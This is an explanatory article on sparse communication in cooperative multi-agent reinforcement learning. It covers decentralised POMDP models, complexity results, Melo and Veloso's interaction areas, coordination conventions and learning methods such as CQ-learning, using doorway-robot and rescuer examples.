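# Sparse communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when agents must coordinate and how few interactions are enough

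## Teams that act on partial information

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a drone, a car at a crossing or a piece of software. Often the agents work towards one goal but each senses only part of the situation, so they can usually do better by exchanging messages. But messages use bandwidth, battery charge and time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that two robots pushing a box together may spend time communicating that they could have spent pushing. Researchers who work on sparse communication study how few exchanges a team needs to keep performing well, and when those exchanges should happen.

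### From one agent to a team

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward at each time step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The agent learns by using the rewards to change its policy so that its expected return goes up. In a team, all the agents share one reward, and the total of that reward over time is the team return.

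If an agent observes the full state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the agent observes the state only in part, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A single agent can cope with partial observation by keeping a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updating it after each observation. The belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

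With two agents, each may need to track what the other believes as well as where it is. *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011) describes two robots in two rooms of ten cells each, joined by a doorway one cell wide. Each robot has its own goal cell, and their routes meet at the doorway. The team earns a reward of 1 for each robot at its goal and loses 20 if both robots are in the doorway at once. A move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is. Each robot always senses its own cell. In the original example, the robots also see each other near the door, in what Melo and Veloso call an interaction area, a region where one robot's best move depends on the other. If the robots couldn't see each other there, Robot 1 couldn't work out Robot 2's position by counting steps, because moves fail at random. It would need a belief about where Robot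 2 is and about what Robot 2 believes, since Robot 2 will act on those beliefs.

The standard model for such problems is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein and his co-authors first presented in 2000. For two agents it consists of the items ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩:

- S is the set of states. In the doorway problem a state is a pair of positions, and 21 cells for each robot make 441 states.
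- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent, here the four compass moves.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R(s, a₁, a₂) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations each agent can receive, and O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability of each pair of them.
- T is the horizon, the number of steps. Problems without a fixed end use the discount factor γ instead.

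A local policy maps an agent's own history of observations to an action. A joint policy is one local policy per agent, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected team return.

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. The doorway problem is a Dec-MDP because the two robots' positions together reveal the full state, although neither robot observes all of it alone. If the door sometimes jams and no robot can sense this, the problem is still a Dec-POMDP but no longer a Dec-MDP, because the robots can be uncertain about the state even when they share everything they sense.

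*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a small example to show how much a team can lose by acting on partial information. A victim is behind one of two doors. Each of two rescuers receives a private hint that is right 80% of the time, and each must pick a door. The team scores 10 if both pick the right door and −10 if both pick the wrong one. A planner who sees both hints can score 6.0 on average. If the team loses 20 points when the rescuers pick different doors, rescuers who can't talk do best to ignore their hints and always take the same door, which gives an average of 0, compared with −0.4 for following the hints. If the penalty is only 2, following the hints gives 5.36. Communication could therefore add at most 6.0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The hints are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty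 for picking different doors.

### Adding messages to the model

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, extend the model with two items and call the result a Dec-POMDP-Com:

⟨S, A₁, A₂, Σ, C_Σ, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

Σ is the alphabet of messages, and C_Σ gives the cost of sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message, which has zero cost and represents silence. Each agent's local policy now has two parts: an action policy, which selects an action based on the observations and messages the agent has received so far, and a communication policy, which selects a message based on the same information. The team tries to maximise expected reward minus the cost of the messages.

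Within a time step, each agent observes, may send a message, receives the others' messages, and then acts. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) use this order in their version of the model in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, and assume that messages arrive instantly and intact. Messages earn no reward of their own, so a message can increase the team's reward only by changing what a teammate believes and, as a result, does.

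Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that some well-known neural network designs pass messages between time steps, so information arrives one step late. This delay matters in practice because a robot beside the doorway that learns where its teammate was one step ago may be too late to stop.

The cost C_Σ can include bandwidth, the risk of giving information away to competitors, and the computation needed to produce the message (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). Putting all of these on the same scale as the reward is a modelling choice, and the best communication policy depends on it.

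### Free messages and no messages

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages don't reduce the team's reward and arrive instantly and without errors, no policy can beat one in which every agent sends its complete observation at every step. If a team that shares less earns a return K, a team that shares everything can also earn K, because it can reconstruct what each member would have known under the first team's policy and choose the same actions. Once every agent has the same information, the team is in effect one agent that chooses all the actions together, so a Dec-POMDP becomes an ordinary POMDP and a Dec-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP.

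That agent's state and action spaces can still be very large. Two robots in the doorway problem have 441 joint states and 16 joint actions. Ten robots in the same rooms would have about 17 trillion joint states and a million joint actions.

At the other extreme, the agents exchange no messages. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is then NEXP-complete, provided that the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states. This means that the problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in time exponential in n, the length of the problem's description. The solution itself may be exponentially long. NEXP contains the class P, whose problems can be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of n and are considered tractable. It also contains PSPACE,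 whose problems need a modest amount of memory but possibly exponential time. Since P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time method can find optimal policies for all Dec-POMDPs, and the best method probably needs doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

The number of joint policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations per step. Over three steps, an agent can be in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. The pair has 128² = 16,384 joint policies, a figure Garrido-Merchán also gives. With four steps the pair has about a billion, and with five about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

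A problem with many candidate policies can still be easy if there is a shortcut to the best one. The proof rules out a general shortcut by encoding a known hard puzzle as a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n grid so that all neighbours match. A grid about a million cells wide has about a trillion cells, but its width can be specified in 20 binary digits. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling and −1 if they could not. Since neither agent knows which cell the other received, the team can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both policies encode the same complete, valid tiling. Finding the best policy is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. If the agents could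 tell each other their cells, they would need only two tiles that fit those positions, which they could look up in the table of matching tiles.

Bernstein and colleagues showed the same hardness for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents but left the two-agent case open. Later work settled that case, and Melo and Veloso report that even the two-agent Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete. Pynadath and Tambe combined these results with their own on messages.

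| Cost of messages | Each agent sees the full state | Dec-MDP | General Dec-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The middle row covers all problems with arbitrary message costs. These include problems in which a message costs more than it could ever add to the team's reward, so as a class they can't be easier than problems without messages. The result leaves open whether a moderate message cost makes a particular problem easier.

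These are also worst-case results about exact optima. Accepting an approximate solution doesn't generally avoid the difficulty, because even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP stays in the same complexity class, according to a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the complexity drops to NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations and only the shared reward connects them. That is still hard, but an agent's policy then needs only its current local state and the time, instead of its whole history. The doorway robots nearly meet this condition, because they disturb each other's movements in just one of their 441 joint states.

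### Communication while learning and while acting

The complexity results concern planning, in which someone already has the tables P, R and O and computes policies from them. In reinforcement learning, the agents lack these tables and must learn good policies from experience, so they may communicate during learning as well as during execution. During execution, a robot may tell its teammate where it is. During learning, agents may pool their experience, or exchange policy parameters and estimates of how good an action was. A communication round is one occasion on which agents exchange data. Several rounds may occur within a single time step during execution, while thousands of steps may pass between rounds during learning.

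Communication for training and communication for acting need not both be scarce. A company that trains its robots in a simulator on one computer has all the data in one place, but the robots may later have to share a weak radio channel. For robots that keep learning in the field over a poor link, the communication needed for learning is scarce. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), for instance, bounds the number of communication rounds that agents start while updating their policies.

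Most current methods assume the first situation. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides the field into three types. In the first type, both training and execution are centralised, which requires fast, free and perfect communication throughout. In the second, both are decentralised. The third, centralised training with decentralised execution, is the most common choice according to Wittner's *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). During training, a method of this third type may use any information, which according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the other agents' policies and network parameters. During execution, each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives.

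A typical method trains two kinds of neural network. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy. A central critic takes in the full state, and often every agent's actions, and estimates the return. The training procedure uses these estimates to adjust the actors and discards the critic after training, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The critic makes learning steadier. A robot that learns alone has a teammate whose behaviour keeps changing, so a move that worked before can fail for no reason the robot can detect. A critic with access to both robots' positions and moves can trace the loss of 20 to both robots entering the doorway.

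Central training can't tell Robot 1 where Robot 2 is once training is over. It can teach the robots a convention, such as "Robot 2 always lets Robot 1 go first", or teach them to send useful messages. If the convention wastes time and the channel is closed, the robots still lack the information they need to do better.

### Three ways to communicate less

A team can communicate less during execution by sending messages at fewer times, over fewer links, or in smaller sizes. In the doorway problem, a robot sends at fewer times if it stays silent until it is near the door. Melo and Veloso also describe a third robot whose route never touches the doorway, so the team can use fewer links by leaving it off the list of recipients. A robot can also shorten its message by sending "I am going through", which takes one bit, instead of naming one of 21 cells, which takes five.

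These savings relieve different bottlenecks. Canesse and colleagues point out that agents on a shared radio channel compete for the right to transmit, so fewer transmissions or fewer connections help there. If the limit is the amount of data, smaller messages also help. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) gives an example where only message size is reduced. Every message is sent, but only its first k numbers arrive, so agents must learn to put the most important content first.

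To compare designs that save in different ways, Canesse and colleagues set a common bandwidth budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that an agent transmits to, k is the number of communication rounds per time step (a different k from the one above), and d is the number of values in a message. An agent that sends 64 values to half the team in each of two rounds per step uses as much of the budget as one that sends 64 values to everybody once. Since β caps each step separately, staying silent for most of an episode does not allow an agent to send a longer message later. The formula also leaves out packet headers, delays and lost packets, as Canesse and colleagues acknowledge.

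### Common test tasks

Researchers tend to test their methods on the same few simulated tasks. In Predator-Prey, several predators that each see only nearby grid cells search for a prey, which stands still in the version Canesse and colleagues use. Each predator is penalized for every step before it reaches the prey. This task is not a Dec-MDP, because what a predator saw earlier can be missing from every predator's current view. In Traffic Junction, cars that can't see one another drive along fixed routes through a crossing. Each car can only advance or wait, and the team receives a large penalty for collisions and a small one for delay. The cars' positions together make up the full state, so this task is a Dec-MDP. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the built-in opponent of the video game StarCraft II, and observes only what is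 within that unit's sight range.

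## When one agent's best choice depends on another's

Two robots in the doorway problem can collide because they can't see each other, so neither knows whether the other is about to enter. They can also collide when each knows exactly where the other is. Suppose they stand on opposite sides of the door. One of them should wait, but "Robot 1 goes first" and "Robot 2 goes first" may be equally good plans. Both enter if each follows the plan that favours itself, and both wait if each defers. These robots lack an agreement about who goes first, which a convention fixed in advance can supply. Robots that can't see each other also lack information, which they can get only from a sensor or a message.

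Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents each send a 0 or a 1, and the team scores 1 if the symbols match. "Always send 0" and "always send 1" are both perfect conventions. Suppose one training run produces a pair of agents that always send 0, and another produces a pair that always send 1. Each pair scores 1, but a new pair made of one agent from each run scores 0, although neither agent learned badly. This failure doesn't show up in the training scores, so Garrido-Merchán recommends also testing agents from separate training runs together, which researchers call cross-play.

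Agents can also settle on a poor plan and stay there. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in a team with one shared reward, this is equivalent to each agent's policy being a best reply to the others'. The best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any gain one agent could make alone would also be a gain for the team. But bad joint policies can be equilibria too. Garrido-Merchán's proof uses two agents who each choose 0 or 1. The team receives K if both choose 1, receives nothing if both choose 0, and loses P if they differ. Once both agents choose 0, switching alone makes the team lose P, so neither agent switches, however large K is.

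### The penalty for choosing differently

The game of the two rescuers, whose private hints are each right 80% of the time, involves both needs. Let p be the team's score if they pick different doors. If both follow their hints, they are both right (10 points) with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both wrong (−10 points) with probability 0.04, and split with probability 0.32. Their average score is

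0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p

If they ignore the hints and always take the same door, they average 0. Following the hints is therefore better only if the penalty for splitting up is smaller than 18.75, so the best policy is to follow them when the penalty is 2 and ignore them when it is 20. Garrido-Merchán suggests checking the penalty for miscoordination before concluding from benchmark results that training failed, because an agent that ignores its observations may be behaving optimally.

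Without messages, the rescuers can agree by always going left, which ignores their hints, or they can each follow their own hint and split up about a third of the time. With a single one-bit message, one rescuer can tell the other which door its hint favours, and both go there. They never split up and are right 80% of the time, so they average 8 − 2 = 6.0, as much as a planner who sees both hints. The second hint doesn't help the planner, because when the hints disagree, each door is equally likely. The receiver's hint was as accurate as the sender's, so the message helps by getting both rescuers to act on the same hint.

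### Do the standard tasks contain these needs?

An agent may not need the parts of the state that a task hides from it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks, including small StarCraft-style battles and the card game Hanabi. They compared agents with memory to agents that react only to their current observation. Only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high returns, and in the rest the current observation was usually enough.

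Tessera and colleagues also measured the two needs separately. For information, they estimated how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history already predicts. For agreement, they measured how strongly the actions of agents i and j go together within a single step:

I(Aᵢ ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

This is the mutual information between the two actions, given both agents' current observations. It is zero if the actions are independent once the observations are known. One would expect a positive value if the agents had adopted a convention, such as heading for different landmarks, but the value alone doesn't show whether the task required that convention or the agents arrived at it arbitrarily.

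The results differed widely between tasks. In Speaker-Listener, an agent that can't move sees the goal and has to guide another agent, which learns about the goal only through a message of three numbers. Memory improved the return by 14.84 points in this task, compared with 2.50 in Simple Spread, a task from the same suite. However, all these measures describe what trained agents do. An agent can't act on information it never receives, so its behaviour may not reveal a need for information that no sensor or channel provides.

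### Independent transitions and rewards

Agents need nothing from each other if their problems are completely separate. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues set out the conditions for this in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2004). Their example is a group of Mars rovers that each explore their own area and can't communicate until their next contact with ground control. The paper divides the state into a part sᵢ for each agent i and a part s₀ for external features that no agent can influence, such as the weather or the time. Agent i's local state consists of sᵢ and s₀.

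- **Transition independence:** each agent's next state depends only on its own local state, its own action and the external features. The probability of a joint transition is then a product, P₀(s′₀ | s₀) × P₁(s′₁ | s₁, s₀, a₁, s′₀) × P₂(s′₂ | s₂, s₀, a₂, s′₀), with one further factor for every further agent.
- **Observation independence:** what an agent observes depends only on its own local state and action. If one rover leaves a marker on a rock, the other must not be able to detect it.
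- **Reward independence:** the team's reward is a function of separate local rewards, and an agent that raises its own local reward always raises the team's. The simplest case is a sum, R = R₁ + R₂.

If all three conditions hold and each agent fully observes its own local state, the Dec-MDP splits into one ordinary MDP per agent. Becker and colleagues point out that the problem remains difficult if even one condition fails. In the rover example, the rewards are not independent. If two rovers run the same experiment where their areas overlap, the data is redundant and worth less than the sum of the two results. Two pictures of the same site from different angles may be worth more than the sum, because together they allow a 3D model. Melo and Veloso report that a Dec-MDP with independent rewards but without independent transitions is still NEXP-complete, so it is no easier than the general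 problem in the worst case.

Many practical problems nearly meet all the conditions, and planners can exploit this. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (2015) groups other agents' actions that lead to the same reward, so that an agent's plan has to distinguish only between the few that matter to it. *Interaction Structure and Dimensionality Reduction in Decentralized MDPs* (Allen, Petrik and Zilberstein, 2008) uses the type and number of interactions between agents to derive bounds on how hard a problem can be.

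### Interaction areas

In the doorway problem, the reward is almost a sum:

r = r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) − 20 × [both robots in the doorway]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the robots' positions, and the bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The robots' movements are also almost independent. A move fails with probability 0.2, which rises to 0.4 only when both robots are in the doorway. Melo and Veloso call this joint state an interaction state.

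An interaction area also includes states around the interaction state, because a robot that learns of its teammate only once it is in the doorway learns too late to react. For the doorway, Melo and Veloso use the joint states in which each robot is either in the doorway or in one of the two cells beside it. There are 3 × 3 = 9 of these, about 2% of the 441 joint states. A larger area would also satisfy their definition. The robots can spend well over 2% of their time in the area, since both of their routes lead through the door.

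Melo and Veloso call the resulting model a decentralised sparse-interaction MDP, or Dec-SIMDP. It consists of:

- one MDP for each agent, which describes the agent's task as if the others weren't there
- a set of interaction areas, each with a joint MDP for the agents involved in it.

In an interaction area, the agents involved know one another's local states because they can see each other or communicate. Elsewhere, each agent knows only its own. A Dec-SIMDP with no interaction areas is a set of separate MDPs, and one whose whole state space is an interaction area is a single MDP for the whole team. The model is useful for the many problems between these extremes.

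The model assumes that communication inside an area is free and immediate, so it shows where sharing information can help but not whether the benefit would justify sending a message. Someone also has to specify the areas in advance, unless an algorithm discovers them from experience.

### Planning for one agent at a time

To plan in a Dec-SIMDP, Melo and Veloso take each agent in turn and guess the others' policies. The others then become part of that agent's environment, which leaves a single-agent POMDP. This would work poorly in a general Dec-POMDP, because a wrong guess would soon give the agent a wrong idea of where the others are. In a Dec-SIMDP, such an error matters little outside the interaction areas, and inside them the agent can see where the others are.

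The two versions of the method differ in what they assume about the other agents. Myopic Planning for Sparse Interactions (MPSI) assumes they pursue their own goals and ignore interactions, while Look-Ahead Planning for Sparse Interactions (LAPSI) assumes they follow the best joint policy for a team that always sees the full state.

For two agents, the method gives each action a of agent k a value α(x, a) in each joint state x:

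α(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_{y in an area} P(y) max_u α(y, u) + γ Σ_{yₖ} max_u Σ_{y₋ₖ : y outside} P(y) α(y, u)

Here y is the next joint state, yₖ is agent k's part of it, y₋ₖ is the teammate's part, u is agent k's next action, and P(y) is the probability of reaching y under the guessed policy. Inside an area, agent k sees the teammate before it chooses u, so it can choose the best action for each joint state, and the maximum comes inside the sum. Outside, agent k knows only its own position and has to choose one action for all the places the teammate might be, so the maximum comes before the sum over those places.

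During execution, the agent keeps a belief about the teammate's position and takes the action with the highest average α. Not seeing the teammate also updates this belief. For example, if Robot 1 is beside the door and can't see Robot 2, then Robot 2 is not near the door.

For two agents and a fixed guess, a computer can find these values in polynomial time. They are approximate, because the calculation treats the teammate's position as known at the start of each step. Melo and Veloso bound the loss with a quantity Δ, the dispersion. It compares the value of choosing one action for all the teammate's possible positions with the value of choosing the best action for each. If the guess is correct, the agent's policy falls short of the best possible by at most

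2γ²Δ / (1 − γ)²

If all the agents share information everywhere, or if they never interact, Δ is zero and so is the bound. A wrong guess adds (ε_r + γε_P) / (1 − γ) to the bound, where ε_r and ε_P are the resulting errors in the predicted rewards and transitions.

The bound is very loose. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Melo and Veloso use, it is 722 times Δ. They estimate it at 3.683 for LAPSI in the doorway problem, but the team loses only 0.067 compared with robots that see everything. On a larger map labelled CMU, the estimate is 44.586, although even robots with full information collect only 2.840. The formula is more useful for explaining where losses come from than for predicting their size.

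### Results in the navigation tests

Melo and Veloso tested the planners on ten maps, running each method 1,000 times per map. The table gives the average total discounted reward on five of them. The robots in the "Alone" column plan as if the others didn't exist, and those in the last column always see the full state.

| Map | Joint states in interaction areas | Collisions per run (Alone) | Alone | MPSI | LAPSI | Full information |
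|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 9 of 441 | 0.409 | 5.919 | 11.130 | 11.992 | 12.059 |
| Map 4 (four robots) | 1,188 of 65,536 | 1.943 | −4.741 | 15.384 | 15.564 | 16.447 |
| CMU | 714 of 17,689 | 0.249 | 0.982 | 2.688 | 2.824 | 2.840 |
| CIT | 153 of 4,900 | 0.000 | 11.120 | 11.105 | 11.126 | 11.128 |
| ISR | 203 of 1,849 | 0.004 | 14.301 | 13.937 | 13.997 | 14.407 |

In the doorway problem, robots using LAPSI come within 1% of the reward they would earn with full information, although they see each other in only 9 joint states. Robots that ignore each other earn about half as much, because they collide in roughly two out of five runs, though they reach their goals about one step sooner on average. Both MPSI and LAPSI avoided collisions on every map.

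An interaction area shows where agents could get in each other's way, even if they rarely do. On the CIT map, robots that ignored each other never collided, so coordination could add almost nothing. On the ISR map, they collided about once in 250 runs but still earned more reward than robots using MPSI or LAPSI, which took longer to reach their goals. Melo and Veloso suggest that the MPSI and LAPSI robots spent extra time avoiding collisions that would rarely have happened.

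MPSI robots are delayed because they have no agreement about who gives way. When two of them meet at the doorway, each sees the other clearly but assumes that the other will not give way, so both step aside. They take 12.8 steps on average to get through, compared with 11.1 for LAPSI robots. On a map labelled Pentagon, MPSI robots need 19.7 steps and LAPSI robots 5.4. More information would not help the MPSI robots, because their mistake is about what the other will do. LAPSI avoids this mistake by having each robot assume that the other follows the best joint plan. This relies on both robots choosing the same plan when several are equally good.

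Sometimes an agent does best by avoiding an interaction. On another map, Robot 1 can reach its goal through either of two narrow passages of equal length, while Robot 2 has a much shorter route through the upper one. IDMG, an older method, considers interactions only once the robots are inside an interaction area, so Robot 1 picks a passage at random and sometimes has to make way for Robot 2. With LAPSI, Robot 1 took the lower passage in all 1,000 runs. The average time to reach a goal was 8 steps, compared with 8.485 for IDMG, and Melo and Veloso note that longer passages would make the gap arbitrarily large. Boutilier (1999) had already proposed this kind of planning in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. His agents include the state of their coordination mechanism in the problem they solve, so they can compare the long-term consequences of entering a coordination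 problem with those of avoiding it.

### Coordination between agents that know everything

In *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) isolate the need for agreement. Their two robots try to minimise a shared cost. Both know the whole problem and neither has private observations, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do. The results therefore don't apply directly to robots that can't see each other.

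In their terms, a solution is coordinated if it is at least a local joint optimum, meaning that no small change to the two robots' decisions, made together, would lower the cost. A solution is uncoordinated if each robot's decision is locally optimal given the other's, which makes it a local Nash equilibrium. In problems without constraints, every coordinated solution is also a local Nash equilibrium. If a solution is only a local Nash equilibrium, the robots could still lower the cost by changing their decisions together.

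In their first example, two robots start at the same point on a line and move to positions x and y. The cost is

l(x, y) = τ(x² + y²) + γ exp(−((x − y)/ρ)²)

The first term is the cost of moving, and the second is a penalty for being close together. (γ is a weight here, not a discount factor.) Probine and colleagues set τ = 0.5, γ = 1 and ρ = 1.5. If both robots stay at 0, the cost is 1.0. If they each move about 0.57 in opposite directions, it falls to 0.886. But if only one robot moves that far, the effort of moving outweighs the benefit of the extra distance and the cost rises to about 1.03, so neither robot has a reason to move first.

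The Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives, describes how the cost curves around a point. At the origin it is

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| **y** | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The diagonal entries are 2τ − 2γ/ρ² = 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, and the cross terms are 2γ/ρ² = 0.89. Since the diagonal entries are positive, the cost curves upwards when either robot moves alone, so each robot is at a minimum with respect to its own position. When the robots move equal distances in opposite directions, the curvature is proportional to 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78, and the cost falls. The team is therefore at a saddle point.

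Probine and colleagues turn this into a general test for unconstrained problems. A point where the gradient is zero is coordinated if the full Hessian is positive definite, meaning the cost curves upwards in every joint direction. For an uncoordinated solution, only each robot's own block of the Hessian has to be positive definite. They also prove that the cost stays constant along any smooth path of uncoordinated solutions. To improve, a team therefore has to jump from one such solution to another rather than move gradually along a path of them.

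In the example, the robots have two equally good plans to switch to, because either robot can go left. If they pick different plans, both move the same way and the cost is about 1.32, which is worse than staying put. With a convention agreed in advance, they could choose the same plan without sending a message. Probine and colleagues instead assume that agreeing requires communication during the task, and look for the times when communication is most valuable.

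### Choosing when to coordinate

In a task with several time steps, the robots may act as a team at some steps and separately at others. Probine and colleagues call a solution coordinated on a set of steps S if the part of the Hessian that covers both robots' decisions at those steps is positive definite. The part that covers each robot's own decisions over the whole task must also be positive definite.

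To find candidate solutions, they run Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, from many random starting points to search for places where the gradient is zero. For each solution, they record the intervals on which it is coordinated. More starting points make it more likely that they find all the solutions but don't guarantee it, and a bad solution that the search misses can't influence the choice of times.

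The team then chooses a probability p_S for coordinating on each interval S so as to minimise

Σ_S [c_S (p_S − q_S)² + p_S f̄(S)]

Here f̄(S) is the average cost of the solutions found that are coordinated on S, and q_S is the probability that the team coordinates on S without special effort. Probine and colleagues assume this probability is the same for every interval. The weight c_S is the number of steps in S, so the penalty grows with the time a link stays open. The formula only roughly models the burden of communication, because it penalizes the team for coordinating less than usual as well as for coordinating more.

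They tested the method on two robots that again move along a line and are penalized for effort and for being close together, now at every step. With six steps, the search found two coordinated solutions and one uncoordinated solution in which the robots swap places for no benefit, not counting mirror images. Joint decisions at steps 4 and 5 are enough to rule out the uncoordinated solution, and the method gives the highest probabilities to short intervals that contain those two steps. With ten steps, the search found a wider variety of bad solutions, including one in which the robots swap places twice. Here the method gives high probability to coordinating from step 3 to step 8. The longer task thus needs coordination for a larger share of its steps, but two runs of a one-dimensional toy problem are too little evidence to tell whether this holds for realistic robots or larger teams.

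A team also can't find the right times by checking steps one by one, or even in pairs. Probine and colleagues give an example with three steps, in which the cost is equivalent to

f = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + y₁² + y₂² + y₃² − 0.8(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Suppose every decision is initially 0, so the cost is 0. If both agents raise their decisions to 1 at a single step, the cost becomes 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If they do so at two steps, it is 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, and at all three, 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. The solution at 0 is coordinated on every single step and every pair of steps, but not on all three together. Agents that agreed on only two steps at a time would never find the better plan.

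## Learning which situations need coordination

Planning with Melo and Veloso's Dec-SIMDP model requires someone to mark the interaction areas in advance. In a new building, nobody may know where these areas are, but robots can find them by trial and error. A robot that ignores its teammate will sometimes receive a penalty that it never received when working alone, and several methods use this difference to detect interactions.

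These methods build on Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. A doorway robot that considers only its own position needs a table of 21 × 4 = 84 entries. Adding its teammate's position raises this to 1,764, and adding a third robot's position raises it to 37,044. The methods therefore start with the small table and add joint states only where the robot needs them.

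### An action that reveals the teammate's position

In *Learning of Coordination* (2009), Melo and Veloso gave each robot an extra action, "coordinate", which carries a small penalty and starts what they call active perception. This could mean using a camera or having the robots broadcast their locations, as De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues explain in *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems* (2016).

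Robot k keeps two tables. Qₖ(xₖ, a) covers its own position xₖ and contains the ordinary moves plus "coordinate". Qₖᶜ(x, a) covers the joint position x and contains only ordinary moves. Each step works as follows:

1. The robot chooses an action from Qₖ, usually the one with the highest value.
2. If this is an ordinary move, the robot makes it.
3. If it is "coordinate", the robot tries to perceive its teammate. If it succeeds, it makes the best move for their joint position according to Qₖᶜ. Otherwise it makes the best ordinary move according to Qₖ.
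4. The robot updates Qₖ for the action it chose in step 1. If it used the joint table, it also updates the entry for the move it made:

Qₖᶜ(x, a) ← (1 − α) Qₖᶜ(x, a) + α [r + γ max_b Qₖ(x′ₖ, b)]

The last term comes from the robot's own table, so the robot estimates the value of the next step as if it could then choose its action using only its own position. It therefore doesn't have to learn values for joint states where the teammate doesn't matter.

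The robot learns the value of "coordinate" from experience, as it does for any other action. Suppose that entering the doorway without looking leads to a collision one time in five. If the penalty for a collision is 20, the robot loses 4 on average by not looking, so it does better to look, which has a penalty of only 1. In the far corner of the room, looking still loses 1 but prevents no collisions. In the grid-world tests, the robots learned to coordinate where they needed to and to act independently elsewhere.

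However, the robots didn't find the interaction areas entirely by themselves. They learned when to use active perception, but in Melo and Veloso's tests, active perception relied on the designer's predefined list of the states that needed coordination.

### Comparing rewards alone and in company

CQ-learning (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2010) does not need a list of the situations that require coordination. Each robot first learns its task alone and records what reward to expect from each move. The robots then work together and keep samples of their recent rewards. If a statistical test finds that a move's rewards have changed, the robot sorts them by its teammate's position to see which positions matter. It then adds those combinations of its own and its teammate's positions to its table as joint states. The paper also describes a version without solo training, which looks for changes in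 the rewards over time.

Suppose a robot enters a doorway from the west, and assume that every move succeeds. The numbers in this example are invented. When Robot 1 is alone, it always receives 0 for this move. With Robot 2 present, its last 20 entries include 5 collisions at −20 each, so the average is −5. A t-test compares the change in the average with the variation in the samples, and here it gives a probability of about 2% that a difference this large would arise by chance. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so Robot 1 flags the move. With only 3 collisions, the probability would be about 8%, and Robot 1 would not flag the move even though collisions still occur.

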